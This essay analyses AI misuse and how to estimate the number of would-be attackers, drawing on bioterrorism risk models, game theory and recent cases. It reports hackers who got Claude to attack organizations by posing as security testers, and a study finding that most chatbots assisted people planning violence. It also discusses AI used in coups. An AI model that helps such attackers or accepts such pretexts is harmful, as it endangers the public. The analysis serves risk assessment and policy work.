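Some accounts of the case say both men used an AI chatbot. In a press release quoted by the Long Beach Post, the US attorney's office attributes the recorded searches to Bartkus and dates them to three days before Park came to stay with him in late January 2025. Prosecutors alleged that Park began shipping materials in October 2022. If so, the plot was more than two years old by the time of those searches, and AI did not give Bartkus the idea. It may have given him some technical help, but the public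 documents don't show whether he needed it.

Prosecutors and police have made similar allegations in other cases. In May 2025, a 16-year-old in Finland allegedly wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing three girls at a school. The following month, police on Long Island arrested a man who had allegedly used AI to build seven explosive devices. AI companies' safeguards may have done little to hinder people like these. In a 2026 report, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that eight in ten leading chatbots typically assisted users planning violent attacks.

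### Spies and extortionists

Most misuse that AI developers report has an ordinary motive. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed that the Chinese government sponsored the hackers. They broke into only a few organizations, but Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making the main decisions.

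Spies want information, so they need the target to keep operating and, ideally, never to notice them. Foreign governments can rarely arrest them, and the usual penalties are sanctions or public embarrassment. The hackers in this operation told the model that they worked for a security company and were testing its clients' defenses. The operation fits the third position very well, but most of the account depends on Anthropic's own investigation, and outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for them to check.

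An Anthropic report from August 2025 described a criminal who stole data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. This person was willing to endanger strangers for money but, like any extortionist, needed victims who could still pay.

Companies can detect espionage and fraud more easily than some other kinds of misuse, so such reports don't establish that nearly everyone who misuses AI is a spy or a thief. Espionage and fraud usually involve many requests, often from several accounts, which gives a company repeated chances to spot a pattern. Someone planning one attack might ask a few questions that look like a student's, and someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer never appears in a company's monitoring.

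### AI as the grievance

AI can also give people a motive for violence. On April 10, 2026, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the federal complaint, he then walked to the company's headquarters and told security staff he meant to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Investigators said they found a list of AI executives and investors, and writings in which he warned that the race to build AI would probably lead to human extinction.

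Four days earlier, somebody had fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center in his district. A note under his doormat read "No Data Centers." Two incidents are too few to show a campaign, but they suggest that people may attack local officials as well as famous executives.

Some terrorism researchers expect such anger to come from three sources: the loss of jobs and local resources, governments' use of AI for surveillance and killing, and direct harm to people or their families. In each case, an automated system may cause harm that no one person clearly decided on. The researchers argue that people who can't find anyone to hold responsible may instead attack a visible target, such as an engineer or a building. They add that AI is changing faster than courts and legislatures can respond, which may persuade some people that peaceful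 methods are useless.

The argument explains why certain people and buildings might become targets better than it explains who would attack them. Hundreds of millions of people have such worries, but fewer than five are alleged to have carried out attacks because of them. The researchers accept this and say that grievance only creates conditions in which a few people may turn to violence. They also warn against treating criticism of AI as a sign of extremism, since much of it is legitimate and suppressing it would confirm the belief that peaceful protest doesn't work.

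The prospect of catastrophe normally restrains an attacker, but someone who fears that AI will cause extinction may attack to make it less likely. Suppose a man believes that AI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and that an attack would cut the chance to 45 percent. If he counts everyone's death as a loss of 1,000, the attack reduces his expected loss by 50. If he counts a long prison sentence as a loss of 20, he goes ahead, even though he wants nothing else from the attack.

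His most likely mistake is the estimate that the attack would cut the risk by five percentage points. Burning one executive's house would not stop several companies and governments from building AI, and it could discredit people who are trying to slow the technology down peacefully. If he believed that the attack would cut the risk by only one point, he would expect to gain 10 and lose 20. Showing such a person that violence would not help may persuade him more than telling him that AI is safe.

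Some people might attack a data center just to prove that it was badly protected, while trying to avoid hurting anyone. In 2018, Greenpeace crashed a drone shaped like Superman into a building at a French nuclear plant to show that the plant was badly protected. A similar stunt involving a powerful AI system could be much riskier, because the activists might not be able to predict what the system would do after they interfered with it.

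### Whether intent and skill go together

Past cases give some support to Jenkins's observation that the people with the least restraint are the furthest from the means. Carus found abundant evidence that some people had wanted to cause mass casualties with biological agents, but concluded that they had lacked the ability. RISE fits this pattern. Ivins and the hackers in Anthropic's report also fit it, since they were highly skilled and apparently had limited aims.

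One good reason to expect the pattern is that scientific training takes years and usually brings a career, colleagues and an income, which give a person more to lose. Colleagues may also notice if someone becomes obsessed with violence. Severe mental illness or a wish to die soon can make a long technical project difficult to finish.

Aum Shinrikyo is the main exception. Its leader, Asahara, attracted young graduates with religious teaching, and some of them later made weapons for him. They did not need to want an apocalypse when they joined. Al-Qaeda also found a Malaysian who had studied biology in California to work on its anthrax program. A persuasive leader can therefore combine his own intentions with other people's skills, even if few individuals have both.

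Tucker reports that Aum failed in ten attempts to attack cities with biological agents, despite its wealth and expertise. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, there would be a 35 percent chance that all ten would fail. At 25 percent per attempt, that chance would fall to about 6 percent. The ten failures are therefore strong evidence against a high chance of success per attempt, but not against a 10 percent chance. The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests, because the attempts came from the same program and probably shared some faults.

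NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a later study of the program that drew on interviews with members, some of them on death row. The interviews are valuable because there are so few other cases, but the members had reasons to play down what they knew or wanted.

AI could weaken the link between skill and restraint. *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI* (Stone, 2023) quotes Gary Ackerman, who co-wrote *Existential Terrorism*, calling AI a possible "force multiplier" for small groups. If training restrains people by giving them careers and colleagues, someone who relies on an AI system instead would not have that influence. The need for patience would still be an obstacle for many such people, though the men in the Palm Springs case allegedly prepared for more than two years.

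### Cases missing from the record

Attackers who are caught may differ from those who are not. Suppose there are ten careless plots and ten careful ones, and investigators discover 80 percent of the careless plots but only 10 percent of the careful ones. The record would contain eight careless plots and one careful one. An analyst who relied on it would think that nearly 90 percent of plots were careless, when only half were.

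Tucker acknowledges that his database contains only incidents that the police or the press learned of. Even a known attack can take years to enter the literature. Carus notes that the first official account of the Rajneeshee poisoning appeared in 1997, 13 years after the event. He also criticizes American intelligence officials for completely overlooking Aum, although the group was openly hostile to the United States.

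The record also includes plots that probably never existed. Carus examined 54 alleged cases of bioterrorism and could substantiate only 27. Tucker commissioned studies of seven well-known cases, and two were apparently false. In one of them, the German government later rejected a report that a left-wing group had been making a biological weapon.

Counting incidents instead of attackers can also distort the picture of motives. In Tucker's data, apocalyptic prophecy is a prominent motive for biological terrorism, but Aum accounts for nearly all of those incidents. Tucker leaves open whether the cult was an outlier or a trendsetter. As of 2026, no later group has come close to matching its program, so the cult looks more like an outlier, though a single new case could change that.

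Each of Tucker's five confirmed cases has at least five of six traits: a charismatic leader, no outside supporters to please, an apocalyptic ideology, loner or splinter-group status, paranoia combined with grandiosity, and a tendency to see attack as self-defense. The lack of outside supporters fits Jenkins's argument that terrorists hold back when they need public sympathy. But Tucker did not compare these cases with similar people who never attacked anyone. If 1,000 other groups and loners had the same traits but never attacked, only about half a percent of all those with the traits would have attempted bioterrorism.

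Predictions based on famous cases have often been too gloomy. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that in the years after Aum's attack, senior American figures expected terrorists to cause mass casualties with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years, which did not happen. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Biological warfare and bioterrorism* adds that few terrorists have considered using biological agents and fewer have seriously tried to obtain them. We can't tell from this how many terrorists did not want to use such weapons and how many wanted to but thought they would fail, and AI would affect these two groups very differently.

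Failed plots may also be a poor guide because, as Kallenborn and Ackerman point out, a successful attempt to destroy humanity might not resemble them, and nobody would be left to study it.

People who considered an attack and decided against it are even harder to find. A scientist who was tempted but held back because of her children, or an official who talked his minister out of a plan, usually leaves no public trace. Fear of loss did not stop any of the attackers in these cases, so the cases can disprove the claim that it stops everyone, but they can't show how many people it does stop.

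## Estimating how many people would try

Risk analysts need a number for how many people would attempt an attack, even though past cases can't supply a reliable one. A government that is deciding how much to spend on safeguards has to compare the cost with the harm they would prevent, which depends partly on how many attackers there are to stop. The usual formula is

E[H] = N × P × h

The expected harm in a year, E[H], is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by a success. Analysts apply the formula to one type of attack at a time and add up the results. To find what AI contributes, Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm with and without AI and subtract. AI could increase any of the three terms. Better instructions would raise P, a more harmful weapon would raise h, and making an attack look easier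 might raise N by tempting people who would not otherwise have tried.

Motive mainly affects N, because whether someone tries depends on what they want and what they think they would lose by trying. It also affects the other terms somewhat. A determined person who keeps going after a failure is more likely to succeed, and someone who wants to do only limited harm may choose a weaker weapon.

### Where the number comes from

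*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of N, the number of people who would try, for an AI-assisted biological attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a general procedure, tested mostly on cyberattacks. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) proposes an automatic score for how dangerous a model's instructions are. These studies and the thresholds paper by Anterola and colleagues get N in very different ways.

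| Study | What N counts | Where N comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | People who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus into a weapon | Past cases, rates of other violence, surveys of extreme beliefs, forecasts |
| Kim and Potluri | Attacks a year in the United States | A count of 30 mass murders in 2017 |
| Murray and colleagues | Attackers, times attempts per attacker a year | Structured expert judgment |
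| Anterola and colleagues | Attempts or opportunities a year | Their own assumptions for cyberattacks; no value for biological attacks |

Kim and Potluri asked a small, openly available model with weakened safeguards for instructions for several weapons. They estimated the chance that each set of instructions would work and multiplied it by the casualties in past attacks. For one nerve agent, this gave 18.94 expected casualties per attempt, or 568 a year if there were 30 attempts a year.

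Kim and Potluri cite an FBI study of active-shooter incidents for the figure of 30, but the gunman in such an incident may not kill anybody. A bigger problem is that multiplying by 30 assumes that every one of these gunmen would have used a nerve agent instead. The yearly total for anthrax counts the same 30 people again. If one gunman in a hundred would switch, N would fall from 30 to 0.3 and the total for the nerve agent would be about 6. Kim and Potluri say their scores should be read as order-of-magnitude estimates. The score per attempt can still help a developer compare two versions of a model, since that comparison doesn't need N.

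Murray and colleagues separate the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes because AI could affect the two differently. An AI agent that runs attacks automatically might let each criminal make many more attempts without increasing the number of criminals. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity, discuss their reasons and revise their answers. A computer then draws many combinations of values from these ranges, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, to show how uncertain the total is. This process makes disagreements easier to find, but if none of the experts has good evidence about how many people would attack, the combined estimate will lack that evidence too.

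There is plenty of evidence on cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues cite the 859,532 complaints of internet crime that the FBI received in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Even so, they start from an estimate of worldwide damage of about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they had to assume how that damage divides among types of attacker. For biological attacks, they judged the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold and used the formula only to identify what was missing.

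### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Righetti, writing for the research organization GovAI, considers only individuals and groups of up to five who try to start an epidemic, which he defines as one that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He leaves out governments and large groups such as Aum Shinrikyo. His model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money;
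- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory;
- the share of those who could also carry out the rest of the plan without being stopped;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack starts an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

He estimates that about 89,000 people have the necessary ability today, and that the chance of one of them causing an epidemic is 0.15 percent a year, for an expected toll of about 2,000 deaths a year. He then supposes that AI enables another 10 percent of people with science degrees to do the laboratory work, and helps attackers with planning. The number of capable people rises to 981,000, the annual chance of an epidemic to about 1 percent, and the expected toll to 14,000 deaths a year. He values the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion a year. These estimates assume no new safeguards and are very uncertain. His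 90 percent range for the toll with AI is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year.

The share of people who would try represents motive. Righetti puts it at 0.3 per million a year for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, 0.03 per million for people with a science degree, and 0.01 per million for everyone else. He gives the specialists a higher rate because they are more aware that such an attack is possible and more likely to succeed. However, Jenkins observed the opposite pattern among terrorists, and people with scientific careers have more to lose. If the specialists were only as likely to try as the science graduates, Righetti's central values would imply less than half as many capable attackers today.

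Nobody has measured these rates, so Righetti compared several rough estimates, the highest of which is five million times the lowest. From past cases, he estimated that about two people in 30 years might have tried to start an epidemic if they could, which he converts to 0.01 per million science graduates a year. He got about 0.1 per million by assuming that attempts worldwide would be roughly as frequent as publicly known attempts by Americans to assassinate a US president. He also multiplied the number of people with certain extreme beliefs by the share of extremists who act violently, which gave between 0.00002 and 0.01 per million. He treats this as a lower bound because it covers only three ideologies. Forecasters' answers for science graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million, and he treats these as an upper bound because some people may have misread the question.

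His own figure of 0.03 lies between the estimate from past cases and the one from assassinations. There are good arguments for lowering it, since most terrorists do not want to kill as many people as possible and a contagious disease could reach their own side. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists toward weapons that do not spread from person to person. There are also good arguments for raising it, since a lone attacker may have few people they think of as their own side, and attacks can inspire imitators. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, so a rate taken from quiet years may be far too low for other years.

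An estimate also has to account for how long people would keep trying. Righetti estimates that of the people who put in a month's effort, 32 percent would continue for three months and 8 percent for a year. He checked this against how long people keep up diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions, though he admits the comparison is loose. If the estimate is right and an AI system reduced a year's work to three months, four times as many people would persist long enough to finish.

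AI may also lead more people to try. In the scenario with AI, Righetti doubles the rate of trying for everyone except the specialists, because an attack that is more likely to work should attract more people. Multiplying his central values gives a rough estimate that AI raises the danger about sevenfold with this doubling and about fourfold without it.

### Ten times more attempts, or ten times fewer

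Righetti's 90 percent range for science graduates runs from 0.003 to 0.3 per million, or from a tenth of his central figure to ten times that figure. The table shows how his main results change if the rates for all three groups are wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Number of attempts | Deaths a year without AI | Deaths a year with AI | Added by AI | Value of added deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
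| Ten times lower | 200 | 1,400 | 1,200 | $10 billion |
| Righetti's estimate | 2,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 | $100 billion |
| Ten times higher | 20,000 | 140,000 | 120,000 | $1 trillion |

(Anyone who multiplies Righetti's central inputs by hand will get about 5,000 deaths a year without AI. His figure of 2,000 is the middle result of many simulations, which need not equal the product of the central inputs.)

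The choice of N can decide whether a model counts as dangerous. Righetti takes $100 billion as the level at which OpenAI's framework treats harm as severe, and his central estimate only just reaches it. The same model would fall well short if N were ten times lower, while an N ten times higher would justify very expensive safeguards. But the risk rises sevenfold whatever N is, so a developer who only wants to know how much a model multiplies the risk doesn't need N.

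Errors in estimating how many people would try matter more when attackers are more capable. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if science graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if the share who would try rises to one in a million instead. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

### What a quiet history can show

Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk. But this limit applies to successful attacks, which depend on both N and P. Suppose in one world somebody attempts an attack every ten years, with a 10 percent chance of success. In another, people make ten attempts a year, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success. Both worlds average one successful attack a century and have an 82 percent chance of going 20 years without one.

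If AI then raises the chance of success to 20 percent in both worlds, the first has one successful attack every 50 years and the second has two a year. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, argues that we live in something like the second world. On this view, bioterrorism has been rare mainly because the technology is difficult, and many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available.

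Ten failed attempts a year ought to leave some trace, such as arrests or accidents, and known cases are much rarer. This is a good reason to doubt the more alarming view, but police do not publicize every plot they stop. Righetti gives the example of ricin, a poison involved in about 0.3 publicly known incidents a year in the United States this century. Some specialists he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year really intend to use it. If known cases understated attempts to start an epidemic by the same factor, an estimate of N based on them would be about 30 times too low.

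### Asking forecasters

Another approach is to ask people for the overall probability. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. The respondents estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities.

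The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent a year. That rose to 1.5 percent on the assumption that an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. With stronger safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, it fell back to about 0.4 percent. The experts therefore thought these measures could prevent most of the added risk without changing anyone's motives.

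A forecaster could reach 1.5 percent by assuming that many people would try and few would succeed, or the reverse. Survey respondents also answered questions about the separate parts of the problem, and Righetti used those answers in his model. Respondents thought specialists were far more likely than other people to attempt an attack. Their estimates of the chance that someone could do the laboratory work differed by several orders of magnitude.

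Righetti also paid six experts and five superforecasters to review his model. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic was 0.1 percent without AI and 0.6 percent with it, fairly close to his own. But they had already read his reasoning and numbers, which may have pulled their answers toward his. For some quantities, two reviewers gave 90 percent ranges that didn't overlap, so at least one of those ranges must miss the true value.

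### Which attackers matter most

A government laboratory and a student in a garage each add one attacker to N. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a model to compare the biological risk from a few powerful actors with the risk from many weak ones. In the model, an actor must complete every step in a chain that starts with the intention to attack. More powerful actors are rarer but more likely to succeed at each step.

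Suppose, in a simplified version of the model with invented numbers, that ten powerful actors each have a 90 percent chance of completing each step, and 100,000 weak actors each have a 20 percent chance. If all of them try and there are seven steps, the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.9^7 = 4.8 for the powerful actors and 100,000 × 0.2^7 = 1.3 for the weak ones. With four steps, the numbers are 6.6 and 160. This matches the main result of *Who Should We Fear More*, that a powerful actor is the likely culprit if an attack happens, but weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls.

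AI could have a similar effect by making steps easier. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) consider a seven-step chain and judge that a freely available AI model for designing proteins could make four of the steps easier. If such a model doubled the weak actors' chance of success at each of four steps in the example, their expected successes would rise sixteenfold, from 1.3 to about 20.

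The result is less secure if one step is much harder than the others. Montague (2023) notes that Sandberg and Nelson said this might overturn their conclusion about who is most dangerous. Suppose the chain has only four steps, but weak actors have a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing one of them. Their expected number of successes falls from 160 to 0.08. AI that helped with the three easier steps would then make little difference to the total, so evaluators need to know which step is hardest.

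The example assumes that everyone tries, but governments usually have more to lose than individuals, so they may be less likely to try. If each powerful actor is only a tenth as likely to try as each weak one, weak actors account for about 73 percent of the successes even with seven steps. An analyst who takes the restraint view should therefore worry more about weak actors than an analyst who thinks states expect to escape the consequences.

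### Attackers who respond to defenses

Apart from Righetti's adjustment for easier attacks, these models treat the chance of an attempt much like the chance of a flood. The Department of Homeland Security did the same in its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism risk, which compared 28 biological agents. It used an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go differently, with a probability on every branch. Experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use, as well as for chance events.

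In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that nobody base decisions on the department's own assessment until the department had corrected that assessment's faults. One of the committee's main criticisms was that fixed probabilities miss what DHS calls threat shifting, in which terrorists, as intelligent adversaries, change their plans in response to defenses. If a government stockpiles a vaccine against one disease, for example, an attacker has a reason to pick another.

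Suppose a terrorist will attack either an airport or a stadium, and a successful attack on either would kill 1,000 people. Experts think there is an 80 percent chance the terrorist will choose the airport. An attack would have a 50 percent chance of succeeding at the airport and a 40 percent chance at the stadium. The government can spend all its money on the airport, cutting the chance of success there to 10 percent, or divide the money and cut the chance to 30 percent at both places.

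| Defense | Expected deaths if the 80 percent stays fixed | If the terrorist wants the most deaths | If the terrorist values hitting the airport five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport only | 160 | 400 | 100 |
| Both places | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Assuming fixed probabilities leads to choosing the worse defense. It makes protecting only the airport look much better, but a terrorist who wants to kill as many people as possible would then go to the stadium, where the expected death toll is 400.

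Better-trained experts wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that attackers can research their options before they decide, and may know things that the defender's experts do not. Ezell and colleagues (2010) responded to earlier criticism, including the committee's, in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, arguing that no single method is likely to be enough to assess terrorism risk. Probabilities can still be useful if experts estimate them separately for each defense the government is considering. In the example, they would have to estimate how likely the terrorist is to choose the airport after the government has protected it.

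AI developers face the same difficulty. If one company strengthens its safeguards, some attackers will move to another company's model or to one they can download. The company would see fewer attempts, but the number worldwide might hardly change.

### Modeling the attacker's choice

Game-theoretic models calculate the attacker's choice instead of asking experts how likely it is. The analyst works out the attacker's best response to each possible defense, then recommends the defense that leaves the least harm after that response. In the example, the analyst would recommend protecting both places from a terrorist who wants to kill as many people as possible.

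To work out the best response, the analyst has to specify what the attacker wants. Analysts often simplify by assuming that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. That may suit a group that wants to kill as many people as possible, but it describes the Rajneeshees poorly, because they wanted to win an election. The assumption can also lead to the wrong defense. If the terrorist hates the airport's owners and values success there five times as much, they will attack the airport even when it is well protected, and spending everything on the airport is best after all.

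The model should also allow the attacker to give up. Suppose a terrorist values success at 10 and expects costs of 3.5. Under the earlier rule, he will attack the stadium if the government protects only the airport, because his expected gain of 0.4 × 10 = 4 exceeds his costs. If the government protects both places, his expected gain falls to 3 and he does not attack, so the defense reduces N as well as P. A model would miss this benefit if it assumed that the terrorist must attack somewhere, and would exaggerate it if it assumed that every terrorist can be discouraged.

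The statisticians David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks set out a method for handling uncertainty about the attacker in their 2009 article "Adversarial Risk Analysis". The analyst gives probabilities to different values and beliefs the attacker might have, works out what each version would do, and combines the results into a forecast. Suppose the terrorist either wants to kill as many people as possible or is fixated on the airport. Protecting both places is better if the chance that they want the most deaths is above two-thirds. Below that, all the money should go to the airport.

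This approach reflects the uncertainty better, but the two-thirds threshold helps only if the analyst can tell whether the true value is above or below it. The evidence for that is the same sparse history and expert judgment behind Righetti's rates. The analyst also has to guess what the attacker believes about the defenses and how carefully the attacker plans. An attacker who doesn't know that the airport has new guards can't respond to them, so the fixed probabilities may be right for a secret defense.

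## What each assumption about motive leaves out

A threat model that assumes only one kind of attacker can leave out most of the expected harm. An analyst who can't tell what attackers want might plan only for those who accept catastrophic costs, because threats can't stop them, or only for those who want to survive, because they are far more common. Which assumption leaves out most of the harm depends largely on how many people each kind of attack would kill.

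### An example with three groups

The numbers in this example are invented, and the comparison is derived here, not taken from a published estimate. Suppose 610 actors attempt an attack with the help of AI in one year.

| Actors | Attempts | Chance of success | Deaths per catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the cost | 10 | 1% | 10 million | 1 million |
| Expect to escape the cost | 100 | 5% | 1 million | 5 million |
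| Mean to do limited harm | 500 | 2%, and 5% of successful attacks spread | 10 million | 5 million |

The 500 actors in the bottom row carry out ten successful attacks on average. Most of these stay small, but one in twenty spreads, which gives an average of half a catastrophe. (The table ignores deaths from the attacks that stay small.)

The total is 11 million expected deaths. An analyst who considers only attackers willing to accept catastrophic losses would count 1 million of these deaths, or 9 percent, even with correct arithmetic.

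Now suppose that a successful attack by someone who accepts the cost would kill 1 billion people, and nothing else changes. Those ten actors then account for 100 million of 110 million expected deaths, or 91 percent. An analyst who assumes that every attacker wants to survive would count only the other 10 million. If such an attack would instead kill 100 million people, each of the two assumptions would leave out half of the expected deaths.

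There is some reason to expect the deadliest attacks to come from people who accept catastrophic harm, since a person who wants everyone dead has no reason to choose a less deadly weapon. But a deadlier weapon may be harder to make. If the chance of success fell from 1 percent to 0.01 percent as the death toll rose to 1 billion, the expected deaths from this group would return to 1 million.

The number of attempts also matters, and published estimates of it can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If only one actor, rather than ten, accepts catastrophic losses, that actor accounts for 1 percent of the expected deaths in the milder version and 50 percent in the severe one.

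The assumption about motive also affects which safeguards seem worth buying. Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures. Better detective work would convince half of the actors who expect to escape that they won't, and they would give up. Tighter access to AI models would halve the chance of success for actors who accept the consequences. For simplicity, assume that neither measure affects anyone else.

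| Measure | Deaths prevented if the worst attack kills 10 million | Deaths prevented if it kills 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Better detective work | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Tighter access | 0.5 million | 50 million |

An analyst who considers only attackers willing to accept the cost would conclude that detective work prevents no deaths in either case, and one who considers only attackers who want to survive would conclude the same about tighter access.

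### Arguments over which attacker to assume

The closest published argument concerns attackers' power, not what they would sacrifice. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) used biological weapons to show how assuming a different attacker can reverse a conclusion. Someone worried about terrorists would not want capable AI models to be freely available. But Ngo thinks military programs have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. Governments will have AI whether or not companies publish their models, so someone worried about governments might want more open models, which everyone else could use for defense.

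Ngo proposes studying "misaligned coalitions," groups of humans and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. He would usually set aside the question of who is in charge within a coalition, which would remove some questions about motive. He still separates small coalitions from large ones, because people who fear small ones worry that AI will spread too widely, while people who fear large ones worry that too few people will control it. His argument can be extended to attackers who differ in what they would sacrifice, as in the example, but he doesn't do this himself or work it out in numbers.

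*Choosing a research topic is a whole research project in itself* argues that proposals for governing AI help by different amounts in different scenarios, so anyone choosing between them should consider how likely each scenario is. This point is more general, but it also counts against conditioning.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that most individual attackers are disturbed, so their behavior is almost by definition unpredictable and irrational. He suggests that the unskilled ones might benefit most from AI that makes it much easier to kill many people. If so, relying on the threat of punishment alone would be reckless. But unpredictable people aren't necessarily willing to act whatever the consequences. Some may never have thought about them, and others may lose interest before they finish.

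Amodei also fears that advances in biology could make it possible to attack people of a particular ancestry. An attacker with that aim would presumably expect their own group to be spared, which puts them among those who expect to escape the harm. So we can't tell which assumption about motive fits an attacker just from knowing that they plan mass murder.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects to Bostrom's argument for surveillance partly on the ground that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is probably true, but a few people can account for most of the risk. In the example, only ten of the 610 actors accept the cost, and they account for 91 percent of the expected deaths in the severe version.

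Assuming that attackers will accept any cost is still useful for narrower questions, such as whether a laboratory's security would hold against someone who doesn't mind dying. But the answer covers only part of the total risk, so an analyst who reports it should also estimate, at least roughly, how much of the expected harm it covers.

### Safeguards for different kinds of actor

The table below is inferred from past cases and the rule for when an actor attempts misuse. Nobody has measured these effects side by side.

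| Safeguard | Actors who accept the cost | Actors who expect to escape | Actors who mean limited harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened punishment | Little effect | Works if they come to expect discovery | Works if they come to expect discovery |
| Access limits | Work best against the unskilled | Weak against governments and company heads | Work against those without other tools |
| Monitoring | Helps only if someone intervenes in time | Also deters | Also deters |
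| Physical defenses | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage and may discourage the attempt | Help to contain an attack that spreads |
| Checks on powerful users | Matter if the actor holds high office | Work against coups and secret programs | Little effect on outsiders |

Monitoring can deter someone who wouldn't be deterred by the risk of a refusal. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on how the arrival of advanced AI could end badly, describes a hypothetical North Korean intelligence officer who is thinking of using an American model for an illicit purpose. He may as well try if the model can only refuse, but he has a good reason to stay away if the attempt could expose the whole plan and get him killed.

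Monitoring someone who has already decided to die is useful only if it leads somebody to step in before the attack. It also misses the use of downloaded models. The essay predicts that these models will keep improving, so it treats refusals on dangerous subjects as a way to gain time for better defenses.

Physical defenses depend least on motive. They include screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early, and preparing vaccines and protective equipment. These measures would help against an outbreak caused by a terrorist or a government, or a natural one, but not against a president who uses AI to cancel elections. If they halved the death toll from every kind of attack in the example, they would prevent 5.5 million expected deaths in the milder version and 55 million in the severe one, and nobody would need to know which group was responsible.

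To guard against that danger, people outside the president's control have to be able to see what the government is doing and stop it. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* raises the concern that legislatures and courts have been much slower to adopt AI than the executive branch. It recommends that the bodies that oversee government, as well as journalists and ordinary citizens, have strong AI systems of their own. An AI monitor could search large numbers of documents for wrongdoing, and its operators could then erase its memory of classified material.

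Some people hope that AI systems will refuse to help with a coup, as soldiers sometimes have. According to the essay, this is a poor main defense because an AI system in a classified setting may have too little information about the outside world to recognize a coup, and because armed forces will want models that follow predictable rules and refuse less.

### Central control and wide distribution

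The best protection against weak attackers may be to let only a few companies and agencies use the most capable models. But this gives those companies and agencies an advantage over everyone else, and they may include some of the most dangerous attackers. Martin concludes that no single strategy is enough, because protecting people from both rogue actors and a permanent surveillance state seems to require contradictory measures.

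The example can show how large the conflict might be. Suppose central control prevents 80 percent of the harm from actors who accept the cost and from those who mean limited harm. Suppose also that all 100 actors who expect to escape are officials or executives who keep their access, and that their chance of success doubles from 5 to 10 percent because fewer outsiders can check on them. The last column shows what happens if other people later obtain similar models, so that central control prevents only 20 percent of the harm from the first two groups.

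| Deaths in the worst attack | Expected deaths without control | With central control | After similar models spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 11 million | 11.2 million | 14.8 million |
| 1 billion | 110 million | 31 million | 94 million |

In the milder version, central control slightly increases the danger from the start. In the severe version, it prevents about 70 percent of the expected deaths, although most of the benefit disappears as models spread. These numbers are also invented, and a government that supervised its officials well could avoid some of the extra danger. But they show that judging central control requires estimating the harm from both outsiders and insiders.

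The last column reflects an argument in Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The best AI models keep getting more expensive to train, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Something that requires one of the world's largest computing clusters today may run on a good gaming computer in a couple of years. A government might therefore restrict the most advanced models for a long time while an ability that is dangerous in the hands of a terrorist spreads anyway. If so, central control could lose much of its value against terrorists while the people in charge keep their advantage, though Toner doesn't draw this conclusion.

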